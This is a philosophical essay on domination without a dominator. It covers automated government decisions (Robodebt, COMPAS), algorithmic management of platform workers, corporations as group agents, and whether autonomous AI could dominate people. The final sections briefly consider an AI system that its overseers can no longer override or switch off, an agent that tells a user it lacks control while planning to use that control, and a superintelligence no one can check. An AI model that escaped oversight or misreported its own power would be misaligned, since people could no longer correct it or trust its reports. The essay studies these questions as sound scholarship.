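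Lipsky's evidence suggests that bureaucracy leaves some people more powerless than others, whereas Arendt calls it a tyranny without a tyrant in which all are equally powerless. A family with money can see a private doctor or move to a district with better schools, while a poor family may depend on several agencies at once for necessities. This inequality gives Gädeke a better case than Arendt for speaking of domination without a dominator, because Gädeke counts a practice as dominating only if it disempowers some people relative to others. She could say that welfare recipients suffer systemic domination even where every caseworker follows the rules, if the rules are among many practices that deny them a say that other citizens have. Pettit could agree that they deserve that say but apply the word "domination" only to cases such as a clerk's power to lose a file.

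## Automated decisions in place of official discretion

Housing clerks in Boston could defeat a rule they disliked because clerks had to apply it. Software could have worked down the waiting list without them. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that anyone who objects to domination or social hierarchy has strong reasons to want automated systems to administer the law. Their examples range from cameras that fine drivers for running red lights to software that decides on bail and parole, both of which governments already use.

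### The case for replacing officials

The argument begins with Pettit's definition and goes roughly as follows.

1. People are dominated when an agent can intentionally interfere in their choices and nothing effectively controls how the agent does it.
2. Laws do not apply themselves, and an official with discretion in applying them subjects citizens to her will.
3. An automated system is not an agent and has no will.
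4. So a system that takes over the official's decisions removes a source of domination.
5. Nobody can be the social inferior of a system, so the change creates no new hierarchy.

Pettit would dispute the second premise. He thinks official discretion is harmless if citizens can contest decisions and see abuses punished, have good reason to trust the official, share equal influence over the law, and live under laws based on reasons that everyone can accept. In his view, someone who loses under those conditions has only had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram reply with the example of a rule that lets police search anyone they reasonably suspect. Even if all of Pettit's conditions hold, the standard is vague and the authorities often defer to the officer's reading of it, so the person in the street is still at the officer's mercy. They add that the conditions, especially trust, are hard to meet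 in practice. They are probably right about searches, although courts could also reduce the officer's power without software by reviewing each search strictly.

The third premise makes automation appealing. A camera has no moods, and a driver gains nothing by being polite to it. Its decisions don't depend on who is on duty, and drivers who know the rule can predict them. Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but in 2022 they considered such AI remote from their concerns.

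They base the fifth premise on Kolodny's remark about old laws. We have no social relations with the dead, so the dead cannot be our superiors, and in that respect an inherited law is better than one our contemporaries make. They apply the same reasoning to machines. But it fits old statutes better than software, which living people maintain and can quickly change.

### Whose will the system carries out

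An obvious objection is that an automated system is merely a tool of the people who design or use it. Sparks and Jayaram partly agree. If a bank writes a lending formula to suit itself, and customers can neither influence nor contest it, the formula only transmits the bankers' will. Even so, they think general criteria set in advance are better than decisions made person by person. Lovett had made this point about laws that a powerful group imposes on a weaker one, since the weaker group at least knows what to expect and its members need not curry favour.

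Most neo-republicans want more than that, so Sparks and Jayaram add conditions. The people's representatives, or those they delegate to, should introduce the system, citizens should be able to contest its results, and it should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. These are close to the conditions Pettit sets for human officials, which Sparks and Jayaram had called hard to satisfy. Automation therefore still requires political control. At best, once citizens control how the rules are made, it removes one of the remaining ways that control could fail. Sparks and Jayaram also concede that an appeal to a human brings discretion back. They suggest that the appeal could be automated too, and that in any case an initial decision free of anyone's discretion is already a gain.

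People can contest an automated decision only if somebody can follow how the system reached it. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that algorithms increasingly make this impossible. "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm, and he adapts his argument from one that David Estlund made against rule by experts. Even if the experts know best, the people they govern can reasonably object to a procedure they cannot take part in or assess. Danaher considers both resisting and accommodating such systems, but doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things we value in public decision-making.

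Danaher disagrees with Sparks and Jayaram about automated decisions because he is concerned with legitimacy rather than domination. Sparks and Jayaram compare the machine with an official whose reasons may be just as obscure, and they count its lack of a will as progress. Danaher asks whether citizens still understand and take part in the decisions that bind them. A red-light camera is acceptable on both views. But a model that weighs thousands of variables to decide who gets parole may have no will and still leave the prisoner, her lawyer and the parole board unable to say why she was refused.

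### Unequal results without bad faith

Sparks and Jayaram also consider Gädeke's claim that there can be domination without a dominator. They concede that if she is right, removing an official's will from a decision need not reduce domination, and neo-republicans would have no special reason to favour automation. They reply that people who care about equal status should favour it anyway. According to the legal theorist Paul Gowder, the rule of law supports equality when officials follow preset rules in good faith, explain their decisions and hear arguments against them, and when neither the rules nor their interpretation draws irrelevant distinctions between people. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system never acts in bad faith, because it has no ends of its own, and that designers can restrict it to acceptable factors more reliably than they could a person.

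The claim about acceptable factors is too optimistic. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* describes COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender in the American justice system is to reoffend. Some of the data it used served as proxies for race. It wrongly marked black people as high risk more often than white people, and wrongly marked white people as low risk more often than black people. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of these criticisms, and whether the program counts as fair depends largely on the definition of fairness. But a system can produce such results without anyone acting in bad faith. Software will also apply an openly discriminatory law as consistently as a fair one, as Blunt's imaginary automatons did with apartheid. Automation can remove the inequality that officials add when they apply the rules, but it does little about inequality in the rules or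 the data.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government largely automated the recovery of welfare overpayments through a scheme now known as Robodebt. A royal commission investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what she actually earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when she needs it. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings people declared with the yearly totals their employers reported to the tax office. Staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients were instead asked to explain the mismatch online. If a recipient did not, or if she accepted the employer's figure, the system divided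 that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. Wherever the average exceeded what she was allowed to earn, the system recorded an overpayment.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights. She then stops work, claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13, and truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that recipients can earn $100 a fortnight before they lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. She receives $6,500 and is entitled to all of it. But the system spreads her yearly earnings of $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each. On that income she would have been due only $50 a fortnight, or $650 for the 13 fortnights. The system therefore calculates a debt of $5,850, to which the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.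 If she logs on and correctly confirms that she earned $26,000 that year, her answer completes the information needed to charge her.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. People without standard full-time hours are unlikely to do so, according to an expert report for the commission, which its author summarises in The Conversation. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

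Disproving a debt was hard. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the staff who designed the first letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Many people never saw the letters because the department had sent them to old addresses. By late January 2017, the online system had charged 99,404 people based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had been through it. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

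Many people could have stopped the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation, and the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, agreed that officials should develop it along with the necessary legal changes. The proposal that reached Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but ministers defended it.

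The bodies that were supposed to check the department did not stop it either. Social Services gave the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, an untrue explanation of the 2014 advice, and he reported that the system met legal requirements. Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases without appealing and went on averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was not permissible, and officials left it in draft. Ministers announced only in 2019 that they would stop relying on averaging alone, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the government's chief legal adviser had rejected the method.

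In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that four other people, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

### Who dominated the recipients

No official singled out the student, and the person who answered the telephone had not decided that the student owed anything. Nor did any official single out the pensioner whose heating allowance stopped because of an old deadline. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of the coded rules as "extremely rigid". The commission found that the rules would stay in place until people changed them.

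But people could have changed the rules, and for almost three years after the errors became public they chose not to. The law, the Ombudsman and the tribunal should have controlled that choice, but none of them did so effectively until 2019. This is arbitrary power as Pettit defines it. Senior officials could even exempt someone who went to court while still applying the averaging rule to hundreds of thousands of others. When a recipient called Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department used other evidence to recalculate it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

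So officials and ministers, rather than a formula, dominated the recipients. They did not know most recipients by name, but neither do the distant owners whom Pettit wants to count as dominating their workers. Gädeke could add that the scheme lasted as long as it did because a welfare recipient's word counted for so little. The commission blamed politicians on both sides for years of talk that set taxpayers against people on benefits, although the evidence before it was that fraud was minuscule. Officials still held the power, though those attitudes help to explain how they kept it.

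Automation changed who held that power. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer could be lenient or harsh with her files. The new system took most of that discretion away from her and left a few senior people with power over far more recipients. She also no longer had the chance to notice that the student had stopped work in December.

Sparks and Jayaram could fairly say that Robodebt is not a counterexample to their argument, since the averaging had no legal basis and no appeal could change the method. But it shows how easily a government can fail to meet their conditions while claiming to have met them. It also complicates Danaher's diagnosis. Recipients could not understand their debts, but the calculation was simple division. The public did not understand it because officials kept quiet about it.

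### Management by algorithm

Companies use similar systems to manage their workers. On delivery and ride-hailing platforms, software assigns jobs, rates workers and sometimes cuts off their accounts. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), workers in several countries said they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Some said that bonuses, ratings and other pressure from algorithms pushed them to accept unsafe work. In a Eurofound survey cited by Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), over 40 per cent of platform workers reported invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and tasks set up like games.

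Sparks and Jayaram expect automation to free people from having to please whoever makes decisions about them. A courier who gets her orders from a platform, for example, doesn't have to laugh at a dispatcher's jokes. They also hope that she can plan around the platform's rules, but for that she needs to know how it calculates her rating. If the formula is secret and the company can change it at will, she has to keep guessing what will protect her rating, with no dispatcher to ask. She may ride through a storm because she once got fewer orders after refusing to.

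She is in much the same position as the bank's customers, since the company writes the formula for its own purposes and she has no say in it. If anyone dominates her, it is the company or the managers who set the formula. The software has replaced a supervisor who carried out their wishes but might occasionally have ignored them.

### Laws that require a human decision

Some governments have responded by requiring a person to take part in automated decisions. Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, a platform may not leave the decision to dismiss someone to software, and it must tell workers how its automated systems track and rate them. The people who oversee those systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Workers can also have significant decisions reviewed by a person and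 contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026).

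California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer who relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the result, for instance from personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The employer must also tell the employee in writing that the decision was based mainly on an automated system, and name someone to contact. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom vetoed a broader bill the year before, complaining of "unfocused notification requirements". That bill would also have covered hiring and promotion, and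 independent contractors as well as employees. The Act's omission of contractors matters because platforms usually classify their couriers and drivers as contractors.

The act should catch mistakes. It does much less about domination, because a Californian employer can normally dismiss an employee without giving a reason. The act bars a manager from firing a stool-maker based on an unconfirmed score, but he may still fire her because he dislikes her. The European directive gives workers a right to contest a decision as well as to be told about it, but it too applies only when an automated system made or contributed to the decision.

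A human reviewer may also do little to check an automated decision. Susienka notes that courts were supposed to use COMPAS as one aid among others but have often relied on it alone, and that professionals tend to follow an AI system's recommendation even when they know its limits. In other cases, the reviewer may lack the authority to change the decision. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complains that in one Australian process a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again.

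### Mercy, an answer and someone to blame

Sparks and Jayaram end with a doubt about their own argument. They suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sentencing them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. One explanation is that a judge is subject to the law she applies and could one day be tried under it, while a machine could not. But judges are rarely tried, and the mere possibility of changing places proves little. If a lottery at birth made some people rulers for life, their subjects could have been rulers too, but nobody would call that system a democracy.

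Sparks and Jayaram think blame is a better explanation. A judge evaluates the defendant, but the defendant can also resent the judge, and that resentment can affect a judge in a way it cannot affect a program. The two are vulnerable to each other, though not equally. People can criticise an automated system but cannot sensibly reproach it, and its designers can often say that they did not foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters, since most marriages have had plenty of mutual reproach and many have still been thoroughly unequal. Robodebt supports their hesitation. Recipients had people to blame throughout, and did blame them, but help finally came from a court that could compel the government to answer.

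Susienka goes further and argues that in some high-stakes cases people have a right to a human decision, even when a machine would have reached the same verdict. She thinks someone facing life in prison, or refusal of a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what is at stake for them and takes responsibility for the decision. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Her view explains the unease about sentencing well, but it concerns respect rather than domination, because a judge could bear the full weight of a sentence and still have far too much freedom in choosing it.

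Some of the things people want from a human decision-maker require more discretion than others. An official can hear a complaint and explain a decision with little discretion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for everyone affected by automated decisions, a plain explanation of how the process works, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. To correct an error, the official also needs authority to change the result. This authority restores some discretion, but written reasons and a further appeal can control its use.

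Mercy is different, because an official can show it only if she is free to refuse it. Suppose a welfare officer may forgive debts but can never impose them. She can't harm anyone more than the rules already do, but everyone who owes money has a reason to please her, and people who are shy or angry or speak poor English will probably do worse than people who know how to plead. Guidelines about who deserves relief would reduce the favouritism, but the more they settle in advance, the less room she has for mercy.

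## Corporations as agents that dominate

The managers who set a delivery app's formula have wills in the ordinary sense, but it is less obvious that their company has one. If it doesn't, then under Pettit's definition it cannot dominate anyone, just as prices and customs cannot. Pettit thinks it does, and he gives the power of corporations over consumers as one example of domination. He developed his reasons with Christian List, notably in their book *Group Agency* (2011).

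### When an organisation is an agent

An agent is something that has representations, goals and the capacity to act on them. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it. A furniture company can be an agent too. Its accounts show what is selling, its budget sets targets, and its staff buy timber and hire people accordingly.

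Most groups do not meet the conditions for agency. The pedestrians on a street have no common goal. Strikers do, but List thinks that each is still acting on her own intentions, even though they achieve something together. A company has a common goal and also a procedure for reaching judgements that count as its own and guide what its staff do. It is still an agent even if its members disagree bitterly about those judgements.

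### A board that accepts what its directors reject

A company's judgements can differ from those of its members, as an invented case shows. A furniture company has three directors and a policy of closing a workshop if and only if the workshop will lose money and other sites can take over its orders. The directors are considering whether to close the Northside workshop.

| | Will it lose money? | Can other sites take its orders? | Are both true? |
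|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. The company cannot act on all of them, so it has to adopt a judgement that most of its directors reject. If the board votes on the two conditions and lets the policy settle the rest, Northside closes, although two of the three directors think the policy requires keeping it open. If the board votes directly on whether both conditions hold, Northside stays open, but to be consistent the board must deny that one of the conditions holds, although most directors believe it does.

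Counting the votes differently does not help. Suppose the board treats its directors as equals and applies the same threshold to every statement. Each statement in the table splits the directors two to one. If the board always sides with the majority, it accepts both conditions but denies that both are true. If it always sides with the minority, it denies each condition but affirms that both are true. List and Pettit proved that groups of other sizes face the same problem. To answer every question consistently, a group must sometimes settle a question by something other than its members' opinions on that question.

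The same thing happens in courts. In an example from Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a defendant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge finds only that the trial used inadmissible evidence, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, even though a majority rejects each ground for it.

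A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose the company's policy adds a third condition, that it can sell the Northside building. Each of the three directors thinks that a different condition fails and that the other two are met, so every condition has two votes in its favour. If the board votes on the conditions, it will close Northside even though all three directors believe the policy requires keeping it open.

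A director who foresaw this could prevent it by voting that a condition is not met when she thinks it is. If directors often vote that way, the board's apparent reasoning is a contest between their wishes, and there is less reason to think the company has a will of its own. But voting this way is harder in a large organisation. The finance department may decide in January whether Northside will lose money, and the production department may decide in March whether Northside's orders can move, without either knowing what will follow from its answer.

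### Power that no manager has

A company's power can differ from its members' power in the same way. A packer at the furniture company wants to speak at a public meeting against the company's plan to build on a playing field. The law where she lives lets employers dismiss people without giving a reason. Her supervisor cannot dismiss anyone and only sends attendance records to the personnel manager. The personnel manager must follow a written policy that allows dismissal for theft, violence or long unexplained absence. Each director has one vote and cannot individually give the personnel manager orders. The supervisor, personnel manager and directors all like the packer, and none of them wants to punish her for what she says.

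No single person in the company can dismiss the packer for speaking. But the board can change the dismissal policy at any meeting, and the personnel manager would have to apply the new one the next morning. Pettit describes an employer who could fire an employee for speaking for or against the government, but lets her say what she likes at election time. That employee speaks with her employer's permission, and so does the packer. The policy restrains the packer's supervisor and the personnel manager, but it doesn't restrain the company, just as a master's promise doesn't restrain the master. A law against unfair dismissal would restrain the company if it gave the packer an impartial hearing, because the company could not repeal it.

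One could say instead that the directors dominate her together, as the three masters in Simpson's example dominate their slave. The choice often makes little difference. When a large employer can threaten to leave a town, *Up Close and Personal* suggests that either the corporation or its board dominates the residents, without choosing between them. But the choice matters when a company's procedures lead to a closure that no director wants. It also matters when the directors change. Over ten years, every director may be replaced while the packer works under the same contract. It is simpler to say that the company has dominated her throughout than that a series of directors has.

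The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a related claim about employers, writing in a passage quoted by Philosophy Break that "most workplace governments in the United States are dictatorships" and that they dominate workers as well as govern them. Her comparison with governments is apt, because a state's power also belongs to an organisation whose officials come and go. Pettit says that a local council would dominate the residents of one part of town if it had the power to discriminate against them, even if no councillor had that power alone. An electricity company that could cut off any household without a reason would likewise dominate its customers if they had no other supplier.

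Some of Pettit's collective dominators are much simpler than a company. He thinks even the lifeguards in his example, who only follow ready-made plans, would dominate the bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. In earlier work, Pettit denied that a team like this had a will, but he sets that restriction aside in his 2026 draft. On his more recent view, a dominator doesn't need to be able to deliberate much.

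### Whether talk of a company's will is shorthand

List uses an argument from explanation against a view many people would hold, that a company's will is only a manner of speaking. On this view, when someone says that Microsoft intends to increase its profits, they mean that its managers or shareholders do.

1. Social scientists cannot make sense of how some organisations behave without treating them as agents.
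2. If the best explanation of something's behaviour has to credit it with a property, that is a provisional reason to believe it has the property.
3. So there is a provisional reason to believe that these organisations are agents.

List supports the first premise with economists' models of the firm and with studies of the Cold War that treat the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He remarks that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would count something as an agent if people can usefully predict what it will do by treating it as one. List regards successful prediction only as evidence of agency, and thinks the organisation must really have representations, goals and the capacity to act.

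The first premise is the weak point, because an explanation that mentions only directors, votes and rules might work equally well. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the theory against court decisions and finds no break between groups' attitudes and their members'. It concludes that the voting paradoxes concern how to design institutions and do not reveal group minds. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account of how individuals align their intentions. That account seems well suited to explaining a strike, but less suited to explaining why a board closes a workshop that none of its directors wants to close.

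Neo-republicans could be wrong about part of this argument and still be right that the company dominates the packer. Suppose that "the company can dismiss her" is shorthand for a complicated fact about what directors and managers would do under certain rules. She can still speak only as long as the company does not decide against her, and nothing outside the company controls that decision. On this view, several people acting together dominate her, whereas List and Pettit would say that a single agent does. The shorthand view fails only if it treats the sentence as a claim about what particular individuals want, since the Northside directors all wanted the workshop to stay open.

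### Companies that feel nothing and know a great deal

A company has no experiences. List (2016), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, approaches the question through integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how a system combines information. In his later article, he says that consciousness seems to require massive, fast internal feedback of the kind found in the mammalian cortex, and that no existing company has anything like it. He doesn't think this prevents companies from being agents, because his three conditions for agency concern how a system functions. But he thinks that nothing can have moral importance in its own right without at least the potential for consciousness, so a university may have rights only because they help it serve people.

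Experience matters in the same way for the victims of domination. Pettit agrees with Kolodny that domination is a serious evil only insofar as natural persons suffer it. But the dominator's feelings make no difference to what the packer can safely do. She is spared a master's contempt and his pleasure at her fear, which made many slaves' lives more wretched, but Pettit counts even the kindly slave-owner, who felt neither, as a dominator.

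Pettit's requirement that a dominator be aware of its power is harder to apply to a company. Suppose the furniture company buys a smaller firm whose old contracts let it evict workers from their cottages at a day's notice. While the contracts sit in an unopened box, the company is like the visitor to the park who doesn't know there is a gun in his bag. A filing clerk then opens the box, reads the eviction clause and tells no one. She knows about the power, but it would be odd to say that the company does, because her knowledge cannot yet guide any of its decisions. Once she tells the department that manages the cottages, the department can use the clause, so the company knows about the power even if its directors never hear of it.

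This test also fits the distant owners whom Pettit wants to count as dominators. They don't need to know any worker by name if the company keeps a payroll and has people whose job is to act on it. But the test makes a company's awareness depend on how it is organised, so two firms whose employees know the same facts may differ in what they can do to their tenants.

### Responsibility inside an organisation

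Another objection is that blaming a company lets the people in it escape blame. List discusses a disaster that Pettit had used to argue the opposite, the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company's safety procedures were terrible. The law treated only individuals, not the company, as responsible agents, and in the end nobody bore as much responsibility as the deaths seemed to call for. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because no one is fully responsible for something that a person would have been responsible for if they had done it.

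List would close the gap by holding the company responsible in addition to its members. Members are responsible if they knowingly and willingly carried out what the company did, authorised it (for example as directors or owners), or designed the organisation that did it. The company is responsible if it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, has the information to do so, and controls what it does. List thinks some companies meet these conditions, since they have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge their actions by giving reasons. A court can then fine the company or a regulator can take away its licence.

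This reply works well for the ferry case but does little to help the packer. Even if the company had to answer in court for every unlawful thing it did, it could still dismiss her, because dismissing her would break no law.

Domination thus demands less of an agent than responsibility does. On the republican account, a dominator needs only an unchecked power to interfere, knowledge of that power and a real choice about using it. It need not feel anything, wish to dominate anyone, use its power or deserve blame for having it. (Whether a person can be a company's inferior is a separate question.)

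These requirements may be too weak. List counts some animals as agents, although they cannot judge their own actions to be right or wrong. A fierce dog loose in a farmyard can stop a farmhand from crossing the yard, but few people would say that the dog dominates him. A neo-republican could reply that a dominator must know that it holds power, or that it must also be able to respond to reasons. A well-organised company meets both conditions, so the example of companies cannot show which one matters.

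### Group agents compared with AI systems

List argues that anyone who believes in corporate agents already believes in a kind of artificial intelligence. Humans and other animals are agents with biological hardware, a robot's hardware is electronic, and a company's hardware is people organised by rules. He borrows the phrase "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other social procedures that work like computations. Companies and AI systems both combine information from many sources, and to function well both must keep their judgements consistent and revise them when circumstances change.

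List uses the comparison to discuss responsibility and rights, but it also supports an argument about domination.

1. A company can dominate people.
2. A company is not a natural person and has no experiences.
3. So a dominator need not be a natural person or have experiences.

Someone who thinks only natural persons can dominate has to deny the first premise and say that the people in a company are always the real dominators. Anyone who accepts the conclusion can't rule out domination by an AI system merely because it is a machine that feels nothing. This leaves open whether current AI systems meet the other conditions.

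List acknowledges a limit to the comparison. A company cannot act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. People make up a company, but they usually only create an AI system. List thinks this makes it easier to regard the AI system as a separate agent. Because a board's judgements depend entirely on its directors' opinions and the rules for combining them, he and Pettit had to prove that those judgements could still differ from the directors' own. An AI system's judgements don't depend on anyone's opinions in that way, even if its designers influenced them.

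A sceptic could object that a company may be able to consider reasons only because its members can, and an AI system has no members. List answers that the system as a whole must be able to consider reasons, but it doesn't matter how. That is a fair answer in principle, but someone then has to build into a machine an ability that a company gets from its employees.

The people who act for a company can also refuse. To dismiss the packer for speaking, the company needs directors to vote for a new policy and a personnel manager to write the letter. If the manager won't write it, the company can replace her, but that takes time and may attract attention. If everybody refuses and the company can't find replacements, it can't dismiss the packer. A company's power therefore depends partly on how many people are willing to carry out its decisions.

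By republican standards this is weak protection, because the packer has no control over the manager's conscience. Employees can also disobey for bad reasons, as the housing clerks in Boston did. Still, when a decision has to pass through several people, each of them has a chance to notice that it is cruel or mistaken. Nobody has that chance when an AI system can cancel a worker's pass and stop her pay by itself.

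Legal liability is only a partial substitute. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems could bear responsibility themselves or their legal representatives had taken it on. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. Either way, an owner who must pay for damage has a reason to be careful, but the worker still has nobody who might refuse to carry out the decision about her.

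Companies can lose this safeguard too, as they give more of their work to software. If the furniture company had software apply its dismissal policy and send the letters, the board would have as much power over the packer as before, but it would no longer need the personnel manager's cooperation. David Storrs-Fox discussed a related question, whether a group agent made up of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy, in a talk at the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025).

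## Autonomous AI as an agent that dominates

In the last of the town's five dry summers, an AI system worked out each day which valves to shut and then shut them. Suppose the council can no longer override the system or switch it off. If a company can dominate people without being a person or feeling anything, the system may be able to dominate the households too. But to do so, it must be an agent, with goals and representations that guide what it does. It must also know of its power over the households and have a real choice about using it.

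### Goals and representations

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or rankings of such states. On these definitions, the waterworks system has beliefs if it keeps track of the reservoir in a way that guides its choices. It has desires if it ranks some outcomes above others and works towards those it ranks higher.

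Sceptics doubt that a large language model, the kind of program at the centre of many current AI agents, has representations of the world or goals. It may only produce words that fit the statistical patterns of its training text, and it can give different users contradictory answers. List replies, drawing on the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate picture of the world helps in predicting text, so a model that learns to predict text may acquire beliefs as a by-product. Whether this has happened is largely an empirical matter. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models have internal representations of places and dates that remain stable when the wording of the prompt changes. This is evidence that the models have representations, but it doesn't show that they have goals.

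The case for goals is stronger for language agents, programs that let a language model decide what to do next and which tools to use. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that such agents can have beliefs and desires. They even satisfy the theory that thinking takes place in an inner language, because their thinking takes place in English. Philosophers who think a mind must work internally much as a human mind does could still disagree.

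*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more robustly it adapts its behaviour to reach a coherent goal in different environments. A system that runs a waterworks has little agency if it copes only with the kind of summer it was trained on, and more if it changes its plan when a pipe bursts or a neighbouring town offers to sell water. Pettit's 2026 criterion gives the same result, since he asks whether a system can reliably bring about a goal as circumstances change.

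The goal can still be the system's own even though the council told it to make the water last. Employees also get their tasks from other people, and the council's instruction doesn't say which hundred households should go without. Another objection is that nothing can have goals unless it cares how things turn out, which may require a body and a social life. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, doubts that present systems care in this sense, but also doubts that an AI has to care in order to seek power. The second doubt seems right in the households' case too, because to predict whose water will stop next, they have to work out what the system is aiming at, whether or not it cares about succeeding.

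### Knowledge of its own power

Pettit's awareness condition, as Gädeke reports it, requires the system to know both what it can do and that the households are vulnerable to it. If the waterworks system represented only pipes, pressures and valves, it would know that it could stop the flow at a valve, but not that this would leave a family without water. A language agent that had read the customer list and the letters of complaint could know both.

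Like a company, an AI system knows about its power if that information can guide its decisions, whether or not it experiences anything. This is harder to test in language agents, because what they say about themselves may not match what guides their actions. An agent could tell a user that it has no control over the hospital's supply, then include that supply in a plan an hour later. It would know about its power when it made the plan, whatever it had told the user.

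### A real choice

List argues that a computer program can have alternatives even if its present state fixes what it does next, because "possible" means different things at different levels of description. A complete description of the system's circuits may allow only one next step. A description of its beliefs and goals is much coarser and fits many different states of the circuits, so it can leave more than one action possible. For example, a system that believes the reservoir is low and aims to make the water last could close the valves on the hill or the ones by the river.

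List also requires that the system's goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. If the waterworks system had aimed to save the orchards, it would have shut different valves. If it had the same aim on a similar day, it would shut the same valves.

List would attribute choices to a system only when doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. He excludes thermostats. He also excludes simple chess computers, because a rule that assigns one move to each position explains their play equally well. Many AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them, but List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. He also imagines a drone that patrols a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody specified in advance. It would be odd to say that such a drone never takes the initiative.

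None of this makes a system conscious or responsible for what it does. List thinks something could have free will in his sense without conscious experience, and that great apes probably have such free will although they largely lack moral understanding. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that his framework is structurally ambiguous about functional autonomy. This may be a serious problem for anyone who wants to blame an AI system, but it matters less for domination, because the households complain about what the system can do to them, not about its character.

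The fierce dog in the farmyard may fail to dominate the farmhand because it doesn't know that it holds power, or because it can't respond to reasons. A language agent that can read a family's plea and change its plan is a more plausible dominator, because it is more likely to know that it holds power and to respond to reasons.

### Sparrow's friendly master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, they might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". Many researchers who take this prospect seriously want to ensure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would be friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree even if these researchers succeeded.

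1. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they cannot effectively contest or check what it does.
2. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to check it.
3. Making it friendly would change what it wants to do to people, but not what it can do to them.
4. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate people.
5. People under domination are not free, however well their master treats them.

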